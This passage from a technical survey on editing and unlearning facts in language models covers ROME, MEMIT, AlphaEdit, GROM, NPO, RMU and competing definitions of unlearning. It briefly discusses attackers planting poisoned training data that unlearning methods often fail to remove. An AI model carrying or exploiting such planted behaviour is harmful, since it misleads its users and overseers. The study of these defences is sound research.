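### How far a change spreads

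The figure of 0.6 follows from a general rule. For any other key k′, the layer's output changes by $(\hat{W}-W)k'$, and substituting the formula for the update gives

$$(\hat{W}-W)k' = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The vector on the right is the change made to the subject's own output, and the fraction in front is how much of that change is also applied to the output for k′. The fraction is 1 for the subject itself and 0 for a key with no overlap. If it is negative, the output for k′ moves in the opposite direction. The fraction does not depend on v*, so inserting and suppressing the same fact affect the same neighbours in the same proportions.

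The overlap between two keys depends on C. Suppose k* = (1, 1) and another subject has the key (1, 0). If C is the identity, the other subject receives half of the change. If the first direction is common in ordinary text, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the share drops to a tenth, because the update now relies mainly on the rarer direction. But a subject with the key (0, 1), which shares only the rare direction with k*, receives 90% of the change instead of 50%. The formula therefore reduces spillover onto text in general but increases it onto subjects that resemble the edited one in unusual ways, as another Seattle landmark may well do. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring facts because they expected a linear method to spill over most onto subjects close to the edited one.

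The damage was much milder in practice than in the toy example. Single ROME edits lowered GPT-2 XL's score on CounterFact's neighbouring facts by less than three points. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, so two subjects' keys can differ in far more ways, and a small shift in one layer's output often doesn't change the model's preferred answer.

The same algebra puts a price on each update. The total squared change in the layer's outputs on the stored keys is

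$$\frac{\|v_* - Wk_*\|^2}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

In the toy example, this comes to 2 for inserting Paris and 1 for suppressing Seattle. The value is lower for suppression because it only removes something. In a real model, suppression may not have the lower value, because the search for a vector that makes "Seattle" less likely may end far from the original output. Subjects with unusual keys make the denominator large, so the value is small for both insertion and suppression.

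### Many facts over several layers

Damage accumulates when ROME edits one fact after another. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports that after 10,000 successive edits to GPT-J with zsRE facts, the model gave only 21.0% of the new answers and got 0.9% of unrelated facts right, down from 27.0% before editing. The paper introduces MEMIT, which makes all the edits together. With MEMIT, the model gave 96.7% of the new answers, or 89.7% when the questions were paraphrased, and got 26.6% of unrelated facts right.

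MEMIT gives up the strict requirement that each key return its new value exactly. It puts old and new pairs into a single sum of squared errors and minimises that. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and the columns of R are the gaps between the wanted and the current outputs, the solution is

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

$C_0$ has the same role as C in ROME, but unlike C, its scale affects the update. MEMIT sets it to λ times the average of $kk^{\top}$ over sampled text, typically with λ = 15,000, and a larger λ protects old knowledge more strongly. For a single fact, the update is ROME's multiplied by q/(1 + q), where $q = k_*^{\top}C_0^{-1}k_*$. In the toy example, q is 1 if $C_0$ is the identity, so the edit goes only halfway and leaves the Space Needle at (0.5, 0.5).

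MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds a vector $z_i$ that would convey fact i if it replaced the hidden state $h_i^L$ at the last of these layers, L. It then works upwards, and at each layer l it asks for a fraction of what is still missing:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the change. The method then runs the model again to measure what remains, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, which is another sixth of the original. Ideally, all six layers contribute equally, which requires a new measurement after each layer. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the numerator as the same for every layer, but the contributions would then add up to 2.45 times the intended change.

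Splitting a change across layers helps because the penalty grows with the square of the change's size. If the six layers were otherwise alike, six changes of one-sixth the size would have a total penalty one-sixth that of a single full change. MEMIT can also suppress facts in bulk, since it uses the new answers only in the search for $z_i$.

### Projecting the update away from old knowledge

MEMIT still trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by allowing only updates that have no effect on the keys to be preserved. They take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, collect their keys as the columns of $K_0$, and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions that these keys use heavily. Fang and colleagues discard them, put the remaining ones into a matrix Û, and form the projector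 $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^{\top}$. If every discarded direction is one the keys use and every remaining one is unused, then $PK_0 = 0$, and for any update Δ

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer would then return exactly the same values as before for all the preserved keys. The update itself is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. Compared with MEMIT, P has replaced the term for old knowledge, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

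In the toy example, protecting the neighbour's key (0.6, 0.8) leaves only the direction at right angles to it free. An update along that direction can give the Space Needle its full change and leave the neighbour unchanged. But it also moves a third landmark, with the key (0, 1), by three quarters of that change in the opposite direction. ROME would have left this landmark unchanged. If the third landmark needs protecting too, no free direction remains and the edit is impossible.

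In real layers, too, there is usually no direction orthogonal to every sampled key, because Fang and colleagues sample many more keys than a layer has neurons. They therefore treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero. With this threshold, $PK_0$ is only close to zero, so the proof no longer guarantees exact preservation.

The method nevertheless did well in their tests. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in successive batches, it scored 98.9% on the edited CounterFact facts, against 65.7% for MEMIT. Its score on neighbouring facts was 67.9%, also better than MEMIT's 51.6%, but down from 89.5% before editing. That is a large loss for a method whose main claimed advantage is that it leaves preserved knowledge unchanged. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that the method computes its free directions once, from a fixed sample. Neighbouring facts may be missing from that sample, which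 could explain the loss.

*BetaEdit* (2026) found that, despite the proof, the layer's outputs on preserved keys do change in practice. The change grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than MEMIT's. *BetaEdit* attributes this to the approximate choice of free directions.

In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the projector P does very little at its default setting. In the Llama 3 8B layer they examined, only a few dozen directions exceeded the threshold, so P was almost the identity matrix. Turning P off barely changed the scores in most of the settings they tried, whereas changing the strength of the size penalty changed them a lot. When they lowered the threshold so that P removed more directions, neighbouring facts were better preserved but edits succeeded less often, evidently because some of the removed directions carried information the edits needed. AlphaEdit's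 good results seem to come mostly from keeping the updates small.

### Closed-form unlearning

In 2026 two methods turned the same least-squares idea to unlearning. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, collect keys from the forget set as the columns of $X_f$ and keys from the retain set as the columns of $X_r$. They then look for an update Δ that shifts the outputs for the forget keys by chosen amounts D and leaves the outputs for the retain keys alone:

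$$\min_{\Delta}\; \frac{w_r}{r}\|\Delta X_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|\Delta X_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|\Delta\|^2$$

Here r and s are the numbers of keys, $w_r$ and $w_f$ weight the two aims, and μ penalises large updates. The unique solution is

$$\Delta = \frac{w_f}{s}\,DX_f^{\top}\left(\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^{\top} + \frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^{\top} + \mu I\right)^{-1}$$

Apart from the weights and the size penalty, this is MEMIT's formula with D in place of R. But GROM takes a key at every answer token instead of one per subject, so it also works on plain text that hasn't been split into fact triples. It also computes D directly, whereas ROME and MEMIT find their values by gradient descent.

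For TOFU, each column of D points away from the right next token:

$$d_j = -\beta\,\alpha_j\,u_j$$

The vector $u_j$ is the direction that raises that token's score most directly, and β sets the strength of the push. The weight $\alpha_j$ is 1 minus the ratio of the token's frequency in the retain set to its frequency in the forget set, or 0 if that is negative. A token four times as common in the forget set gets a weight of 0.75, while a word like "the" gets a weight near 0. When Batorski and colleagues set all the weights to 1, the overall score on TOFU's 5% task dropped from 0.790 to 0.727.

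Lowering the scores of content words has little effect on a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a letter. For WMDP, GROM therefore shifts all the forget-set outputs in one random direction, which disrupts the layer's representation of hazardous text.

On the 5% task with Llama 2 7B, GROM reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers from 0.99 to about zero and kept the benchmark's utility score at its original 0.62. A model retrained without the forgotten authors still gave the answers a probability of 0.15, so GROM made them less likely than a model that had never seen them did. In the toy example, this corresponds to choosing β = 2, which sends the Space Needle to (–1, 0) and so pushes against Seattle. The overshoot counts in GROM's favor in the overall score, which was 0.79 for GROM and 0.71 for the retrained model.

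GROM was less selective on WMDP. It lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 73% to 29%, but general knowledge also fell, from 65% to 55%. This was still the best combination among the methods compared. GROM took about 12 seconds, while the methods that train the model took at least 20 minutes.

Batorski and colleagues also tested GROM on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark in which one task is to forget the Harry Potter novels and keep what a fan wiki says about them. The score for reciting passages fell from 99.6 to 2.4, while knowledge from the wiki barely changed. The score for knowledge of the novels' content was 36.9, compared with 28.9 for a retrained model, so some of that knowledge remained. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, which can bring supposedly forgotten text back, raised the recitation score only to 2.9. With SimNPO, a training-based method, the same rounding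 raised it from 0 to 72.5.

Because the update has an explicit formula, Batorski and colleagues can derive exactly how it would have differed if any one forget example had been left out. This could help a company account for individual deletion requests, though it measures only the example's effect on the deletion, not its effect on the model's original training.

### Removing the old output direction

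ZeroUnlearn, by Lin and colleagues, adds a demand that the editing formulas lack. Redirecting a key to a neutral value can still leave part of the old value in the output, so they also require the new output to be at right angles to the old one. With $K_f$ and $M_f$ for the forget set's keys and old values, $M_n$ for the neutral values, and $K_0$ and $M_0$ for general knowledge, they minimise

$$\|M_f^{\top}\tilde{W}K_f\|^2 + \|\tilde{W}K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\tilde{W}K_0 - M_0\|^2$$

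They meet the first demand exactly by multiplying W from the left, $\tilde{W} = DW$, with a matrix D that removes every direction in $M_f$. After adding a penalty on the size of the change, they obtain

$$D = P(A + W)W^{\top}\big(W(B + I)W^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

where $A = M_nK_f^{\top} + M_0K_0^{\top}$, $B = K_fK_f^{\top} + K_0K_0^{\top}$, and P is the projector that removes the old values. AlphaEdit's projector acts on the layer's inputs, whereas this one acts on its outputs.

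That difference affects neighbouring facts, because P is applied to the new layer's output for every key. In the toy example, the old value is (1, 0), so P sets the Seattle coordinate to zero for every landmark, however little its key resembles the Space Needle's. Lin and colleagues argue that the harm is small because 50 facts take up at most 50 of a layer's thousands of output directions. But CounterFact's neighbouring facts have the same true object as the target, so they may well depend on those same directions.

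The results on CounterFact fit this prediction. With 50 facts on Qwen-3-4B, ZeroUnlearn reduced the average probability of the old answers from 14.4% to zero, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 12.8% to 9.4%. With the same forget set, MEMIT reduced the probability of the old answers to 0.8% and left accuracy on neighbouring facts unchanged.

ZeroUnlearn was much weaker on zsRE, where it lowered the score for the old answers on Llama 3.1 8B only from 40.4% to 32.7%. In the same test, Batorski and colleagues lowered it to 4.1% with GROM. Removing the old directions without steering towards a neutral value lowered the score to 36.0%, so the projection accounts for a little over half of ZeroUnlearn's effect.

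Lin and colleagues also tried three neutral values on Llama 3.2 3B: the end-of-text token, "I don't know." and "Hello." Forgetting worked about equally well with all three. On CounterFact, the old answers ended up at 0.4%, 1.0% and 0.2% respectively, and on zsRE the three results were within a point of each other.

For larger forget sets, they switch to an additive update with a projector like AlphaEdit's. Solving for this update exactly would require inverting a matrix with as many rows as the square of the hidden state's length, so they use gradient descent. With 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama 3.2, this version reduced the old answers from 22.1% to zero, and from 19.6% to 5.1% on paraphrased prompts. But accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell, from 20.6% to 12.4%.

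### Linearity and one key per subject

Given the keys, the target values and C, all of these formulas determine exactly how editing one matrix changes the layer's output for any input. They don't determine the model's final output, because the layer's output then passes through further nonlinear layers. A later layer may add "Seattle" back, or amplify a spillover that looked negligible. The algebra also doesn't assume that the layer stores the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the old answer was stored.

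The formulas also control a matrix's output only where the model adds that output directly to the hidden state or uses it as token scores. To check this, Batorski and colleagues applied GROM to other matrices. On WMDP, the second MLP matrix scored 0.63 and the output matrix of attention scored 0.62. Three matrices whose outputs first go through further processing scored between 0.46 and 0.48.

Another weakness of ROME and MEMIT is that they use one key per subject. They compute the key at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the rest of the prompt, so "The Space Needle" has the same key whether the prompt is about its city, height or architect. The share in the spillover rule is therefore 1 for every other fact about the landmark, and C does not protect those facts. They survive only if v* happens to preserve them, which the drift term checks with a single prompt. This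 check sometimes fails. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

The assumption suits encyclopedic facts better than common sense, where a judgement such as "soil absorbs oil" depends on all three words. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, found that MEMIT did poorly on such judgements when its keys came from the subject. They then let the key come from the subject, verb or object, and widened the search for the best layers. Together, the two changes raised GPT-2 XL's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 4.58 points on one validation set and 1.99 on the other.

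## Opposite objectives and different standards of success

The formulas for rewriting a layer need a target output. Researchers find that target, or train the weights directly, by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from doing what they want. An editing loss falls as the new answer becomes more probable, and the simplest unlearning loss falls as the old answer becomes less probable. The two losses also differ in how strongly they change the model, when that change stops, and which outputs gain the probability that the old answer loses.

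### How each loss pushes the output scores

In its last step, a transformer computes a score $z_i$ for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's next-token probabilities always add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Ignoring all other tokens, suppose a model gives Seattle a probability of 0.90, Portland 0.07 and Paris 0.03 after the Space Needle prompt.

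To insert Paris, an editor minimises −log p(Paris). Gradient descent moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, and by more the more the loss depends on it. For a new object o*, this push on token i is

$$\text{push}_i = \mathbb{1}[i = o^*] - p_i$$

where the first term is 1 for the new object and 0 for every other token. Gradient ascent, the simplest suppression objective, instead minimises log p(o) for the old answer o, and the push becomes

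$$\text{push}_i = p_i - \mathbb{1}[i = o]$$

A third loss, −log(1 − p(o)), also suppresses the old answer. Its gradient step equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by p(o)/(1 − p(o)), which is 9 in this example.

| | Seattle | Portland | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the change | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Push from inserting Paris | −0.90 | −0.07 | +0.97 |
| Push from gradient ascent on Seattle | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
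| Push from −log(1 − p(Seattle)) | −0.90 | +0.63 | +0.27 |

At this point, inserting Paris pushes Seattle down nine times as hard as gradient ascent does, because the push from gradient ascent is 1 − p(Seattle), which is small while the model still assigns Seattle a high probability.

As training proceeds, the insertion push shrinks while the gradient ascent push grows. When the probability of Paris reaches 0.99, the insertion push on it is only 0.01 and the loss is almost at its floor of zero. When gradient ascent has lowered the probability of Seattle to 0.01, its push on Seattle is −0.99, close to the full strength of −1. The ascent loss has no floor, because every further tenfold cut in the probability lowers it by another 2.3.

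Because all prompts share the same weights, continuing to train against an answer that is already gone keeps changing the rest of the model. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the scores grow large as gradient ascent approaches its goal, and that the weights can then diverge. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that such models often produce to the loss's lack of a lower bound, because the loss does not reward preserving anything.

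In an extreme case reported in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors. When they asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model repeated the word "always" over and over. This answer scored zero on all three of the benchmark's measures of remaining knowledge, which counts as perfect forgetting.

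The loss −log(1 − p(o)) again has a lower bound of zero. When Seattle's probability is 0.01, it pushes by only −0.01. Guo, Syed and colleagues used this loss in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) to make models forget which sport certain athletes play. They found it more stable than plain gradient ascent, and objected that gradient ascent rewards a model for making the right answer far less probable than it would be in a model that never learned the fact.

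### Where the freed probability goes

When an edit inserts Paris, the probability that Seattle loses goes to Paris. Gradient ascent doesn't specify a replacement, so where the lost probability goes depends on how probable the other answers already were. In the example, it pushes Portland's score up more than twice as hard as Paris's because Portland was already more probable. Applying gradient ascent to the three scores in very small steps until Seattle reached 1% would leave Portland at about 96% and Paris at just under 3%, slightly below where Paris started.

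*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect: gradient ascent concentrates probability on the most likely alternative and can even lower the probability of the others. The effect is stronger when the suppressed answer is less likely. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) instead describes the alternatives as sharing the freed probability in proportion to what they had before, which would leave Portland at 69% and Paris at 30%. In both accounts, the most likely alternative gains the most. The proportional account assumes that the gaps between the alternatives' scores stay the same, whereas the push in the table moves Portland and Paris by different amounts. Shared weights also affect the outcome in a real model, so neither set of figures is a forecast.

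The loss −log(1 − p(o)) doesn't change this. Its updates always point in the same direction as those of gradient ascent, so with small steps the three scores follow the same path. The floor keeps them from going too far, but Portland still receives nearly all the probability.

A model that now places the Space Needle in Portland has acquired a falsehood that nobody chose, but it has at least stopped giving the right city. Unlearning has a more serious problem when the model's next most likely answer is a paraphrase of the old one. In the TOFU data, one invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After Li and colleagues applied a milder method related to gradient ascent, the model answered the question about her language with "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and its word overlap with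 the model's answer from 1.00 to 0.20. Both measures indicated successful unlearning even though the model still stated the fact.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that softmax can only shift probability to other outputs, never remove it, and that some of it will inevitably land on answers with the same meaning. The first claim holds for insertion as well, because the probabilities must always sum to one. But the second depends on which other answers are likely under the model. If the answer being unlearned is Seattle, the fact survives when the runner-up is "Emerald City" but may not when it is Portland.

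Li and colleagues respond by suppressing the model's most confident outputs along with the listed answer. One version of their method adds the most probable alternative tokens to the training target. The other samples whole responses from the model and treats them as further examples to forget. Both versions suppress more of the outputs the model could shift to, but neither specifies what it should output instead.

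### Repairs to gradient ascent

The usual first step is to add a term for the retain set. Gradient difference, one of the baselines that Maini and colleagues tried on TOFU, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where λ sets how much the retain set counts. As *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes, another version replaces the second term with a KL divergence on the retain set. It measures how far the model's predictions there have moved from the original ones.

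The retain term in this objective contributes almost no gradient when the model already answers the retain set well, and the KL term contributes none until the model's predictions begin to drift. Meanwhile, the gradient from the forget set approaches its maximum. This imbalance probably helps explain why, according to Li and colleagues, the ascent term tends to dominate the updates. The retain term also does not specify what the model should answer on the forget set, and *Unlearning That Lasts* shows that the model can still produce gibberish with this term.

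*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the forgetting term itself. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training models on pairs of answers so that they favour the better one. In unlearning there is a bad answer, the one to be forgotten, but not necessarily a good one, so negative preference optimization (NPO) drops the good answer from the formula. Let r be the old answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The loss is then

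$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\Big]$$

As r approaches zero, so does the loss, which gives it a floor. Differentiating it shows that the push is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

This factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and fades as the old answer becomes improbable. β determines how soon it fades. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) sets β to 0.9 and notes that the loss becomes plain gradient ascent as β approaches zero. The table shows the push on Seattle as its probability falls from 0.90.

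| Loss | Seattle at 0.90 | Seattle at 0.50 | Seattle at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.99 |
| NPO with β = 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.49 | −0.77 |
| NPO with β = 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| −log(1 − p) | −0.90 | −0.50 | −0.01 |

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that NPO has a lower bound for any positive, finite β. But with β = 0.1, the ascent push is still at more than three quarters of full strength when the probability of "Seattle" has fallen to 1%, so the bound has little effect until much later. Because NPO only rescales the ascent push, it inherits the squeezing effect. The "She mainly writes in English" answer came from a model trained with NPO.

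For longer answers, NPO applies one factor to the whole response. Weighted gradient ascent applies a separate factor to each token based on its current probability, so tokens that are already unlikely no longer get strong updates while others still do.

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which *The WMDP Benchmark* introduced, leaves the output scores alone and scrambles the model's hidden states. Let h be the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ the original model's hidden state there, u a fixed random direction and c a number that sets its length. RMU minimises

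$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h - h_0\|^2$$

On hazardous text, the first term of RMU's loss moves the hidden states towards a point that carries no information about the text. On other text, the second term keeps the hidden states close to their original values. Both terms have a minimum of zero, and their gradients shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. RMU therefore has a definite target, as insertion does, but the target has no meaning. The model's output then depends on how the later layers respond to an input that did not occur in training.

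Training the model to refuse gives unlearning the target answer it otherwise lacks. The simplest version minimises −log p("I don't know") on the forget set. This is again an insertion, so the target is specified, the loss has a lower bound, and the gradient shrinks as the model learns the target. At the start, it pushes Seattle down by 0.90, as inserting Paris does. Researchers can also use the full DPO formula, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one.

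*Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the DPO version can also make a model refuse questions from the retain set. Leaving out the refusal target doesn't prevent this problem. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports spurious "I don't know" answers from models trained with gradient ascent and NPO, although neither method uses a refusal as a target. In a chat model that has learned to decline questions, a refusal may well be the most likely answer after the suppressed one, and the squeezing effect would then raise its probability.

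All losses that draw the model towards a chosen distribution q by minimising cross-entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$, have the same push:

$$\text{push}_i = q_i - p_i$$

For an edit, q puts all the probability on Paris, and for a refusal it puts all of it on "I don't know". The neutral target that Luo and colleagues propose for unlearning fits the same form. If q gives each of the three cities a third, the pushes are −0.57 for Seattle, +0.26 for Portland and +0.30 for Paris, so Paris, the least likely city, gains most and the squeezing effect disappears. Only gradient ascent and related methods, which push away from an answer without choosing another, have the opposite sign to insertion, and many methods called "unlearning" are not of this kind.

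### Unlearning as editing towards an empty answer

If a refusal target turns unlearning into insertion, one could simply define unlearning as a kind of editing. *Editing as Unlearning* does so with three conditions. Let $f_0$ be the original model and f the changed one. For editing, every prompt x in the set to be edited, $X_e$, should get its new answer y*:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y^* & \text{if } x \in X_e \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

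For unlearning, every prompt in the set to be forgotten, $X_u$, should get anything but its old answer y:

$$f(x) \begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x \in X_u \\ = f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The third condition connects the two by making the new answer an "empty" one, ∅, such as "I don't know":

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \varnothing & \text{if } x \in X_u \\ f_0(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

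A model that meets the third condition also meets the second, since a refusal differs from the old answer. But a model can meet the second condition without meeting the third, for example by answering "Paris" or repeating "always". Taken literally, even the answer "She mainly writes in English" meets the second condition, because its wording differs from the original sentence. The third condition rules out all of these cases, so the second is clearly too weak to define forgetting.

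The argument for the third condition is that a model that has forgotten something should behave like one that never saw it. Developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance about things they never saw, so the right target would be a refusal. But a model that never learned where the Space Needle is may confidently say Portland, and training an unlearned model to refuse would then make the two behave differently. *Editing as Unlearning* also says that unlearning should ideally approximate retraining without the forget set. By that standard, a refusal is a convenient substitute for the retrained model's answer, and researchers need to check how closely the two match.

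Another reason to prefer a refusal is that a company may not want its model to invent a birthplace for someone who has asked the company to delete her data. But this is a reason to want honest answers, and it would apply even if the model had never seen the data.

### The retrained model as the standard

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, reject the definition by output altogether. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set F from a model trained on a dataset D. The standard is the retrained reference model, trained only on the remaining data R. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many slightly different models. Yoon and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions over models. If Θ′ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ a retrained model and $\mathcal{L}$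 the distribution of each, approximate unlearning requires

$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Dist can be any suitable measure of distance between weights or between outputs, and τ is the tolerance. One common choice comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting what a computation reveals about any one record. It requires that, for every set of possible models, the two procedures' probabilities of producing a model in that set differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the factor is about 1.11.

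None of the objectives above aims at this directly. Yoon and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression, RMU as obfuscation, and refusal training as a form of alignment, and treat editing as a separate category. They object that researchers promise deletion but measure only whether the model has stopped answering, though they don't dispute that these methods are useful.

TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It measures how much more probability each model assigns to right answers than to wrong ones, then runs a statistical test of whether the two sets of results could come from the same distribution. But Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model. MUSE uses a retrained model to test for privacy leaks, but for recited text and remembered facts it just treats lower scores as better. WMDP has no retrained reference.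 The retraining standard still appears in papers that propose new methods. For example, *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) calls the retrained model the "golden reference point".

Their case rests partly on the claim that a forget set gives an objective target, whereas someone has to decide what a request to forget a fact covers. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, the data don't determine whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. A fixed forget set and training procedure, by contrast, fully determine the reference, even if computing it is impractical.

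But someone first has to decide what goes into the forget set. Jha and Allouah (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, study requests to stop a model from reproducing a particular song or book. The person asking rarely knows which passages, quotations and near-copies in a trillion-token corpus support that behaviour. Jha and Allouah tried standard search methods for assembling a forget set, but the results varied greatly between models and unlearning algorithms, and the methods didn't remove the target selectively. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases such as deleting a copyrighted book, but such a request can require almost as much judgement as a request to forget a fact.

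They have a stronger argument against scoring a model only by how badly it does on the forget set. The lowest score isn't always the best, because the retrained model may get some of the answers right. On TOFU, for example, GROM overshot by making the forgotten answers less probable than they were in the retrained model. Guo and colleagues make the same point about the loss when they object to gradient ascent. Overshooting could even harm privacy, because a suspiciously improbable answer may reveal that someone asked for its deletion.

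Their most persuasive case concerns skills rather than facts. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and later has to remove them. Teaching the model to refuse every problem in that dataset would satisfy the empty-answer condition, but the model would still be better at mathematics than if it had never seen the traces. Yoon and colleagues call this a derived capability and propose testing for it with new problems outside the forget set. If the retrained model lacks the skill, the unlearned model should too.

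Deliberately poisoned training data raises the same difficulty, since attackers plant examples to change the model's behaviour on other inputs. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the changed behaviour, even when the forget set contained all the poisoned examples. A model can meet a condition that covers only a list of prompts and still fail in this way.

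Yoon and colleagues argue that retraining a model without part of its data can be the right standard even when it costs too much to do for a frontier model, and that researchers can use a substitute if they say what it is. They might rerun only the fine-tuning stage, run the comparison on a smaller model or use a checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training. These substitutes work well for fine-tuning data like TOFU's but less well for pretraining data, because a small model may never acquire the skill in question and an early checkpoint also lacks everything the model learned later.

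Another objection is that users only care whether the model reveals the information. Yoon and colleagues accept this where disclosure is the only risk, but would call that goal non-disclosure. They also accept that a retrained model may make up false answers, or may still give the right one if it learned the fact from other documents, but their definition counts neither as a failure. On these points, the dispute is largely about terminology. They would even accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if papers qualified it with the guarantee they offer.

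### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, divide the field in a similar place but assign the words the other way round. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining", and keep "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour or concept that those examples represent. Let $\mathcal{A}(D)$ be the model that training produces from dataset D, S the forget set and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the training examples that express the concept. The two references are

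$$\text{untraining: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \qquad\qquad \text{unlearning: } \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore classify WMDP as unlearning and the deletion of one user's records as untraining, whereas Yoon and colleagues count the deletion, but not WMDP, as unlearning.

The distinction between untraining and unlearning depends on how much a single example matters. Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score, the probability that a model predicts an example correctly after training on it minus the probability after training on everything else. A single Seattle guidebook scores about zero for the Space Needle's location, since a model would name the city with or without it. If someone asks the model to forget the guidebook's statement, untraining should therefore leave its answer unchanged, while unlearning the city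 requires a large change because its reference model has seen no document that gives the location.

| Standard | Model to match on this prompt | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| *Editing as Unlearning* | One that refuses | "I don't know" |
| Yoon and colleagues; "untraining" | One retrained without the guidebook | "Seattle" |
| "Unlearning" in Triantafillou and colleagues' sense | One retrained without any source for the city | A guess or a refusal |

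Triantafillou and colleagues use the distinction between untraining and unlearning to defend NPO. They ask whether NPO has failed when it suppresses one sentence but leaves a paraphrase, since it may have been designed to untrain that sentence rather than to unlearn the fact. This is a fair question for a fact with many sources, but the defense doesn't apply to the example of the author who writes in English, because TOFU's forget set contains every question about the invented authors it covers. Triantafillou and colleagues themselves note that untraining and unlearning coincide when the forget set contains all the examples of a concept. The answer "English" could still be acceptable, because a model never trained on the author might guess it, but checking this requires a comparison with the retrained model.

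Their definition of unlearning depends on which concept the examples represent, but a few examples don't determine this. Three questions about which city the Space Needle is in could represent that one fact, all landmarks in Seattle, or the locations of buildings in general, and each interpretation gives a different reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer their definition as a sketch. In practice, somebody has to specify the concept, which requires the judgement about boundaries that Yoon and colleagues hoped to avoid.

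Like an edit, which should hold for paraphrases the editor never listed, unlearning in this sense should cover examples that the forget set leaves out. But researchers judge an edit by the model's outputs, whereas Triantafillou and colleagues compare distributions over weights. They suggest that editing could also have a reference model, one trained on the corrected fact from the start. Such a model would presumably also reflect whatever follows from the Space Needle being in Paris, such as which country it is in, but the usual tests of an edit don't require this.

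### A skill that survives the removal of its data

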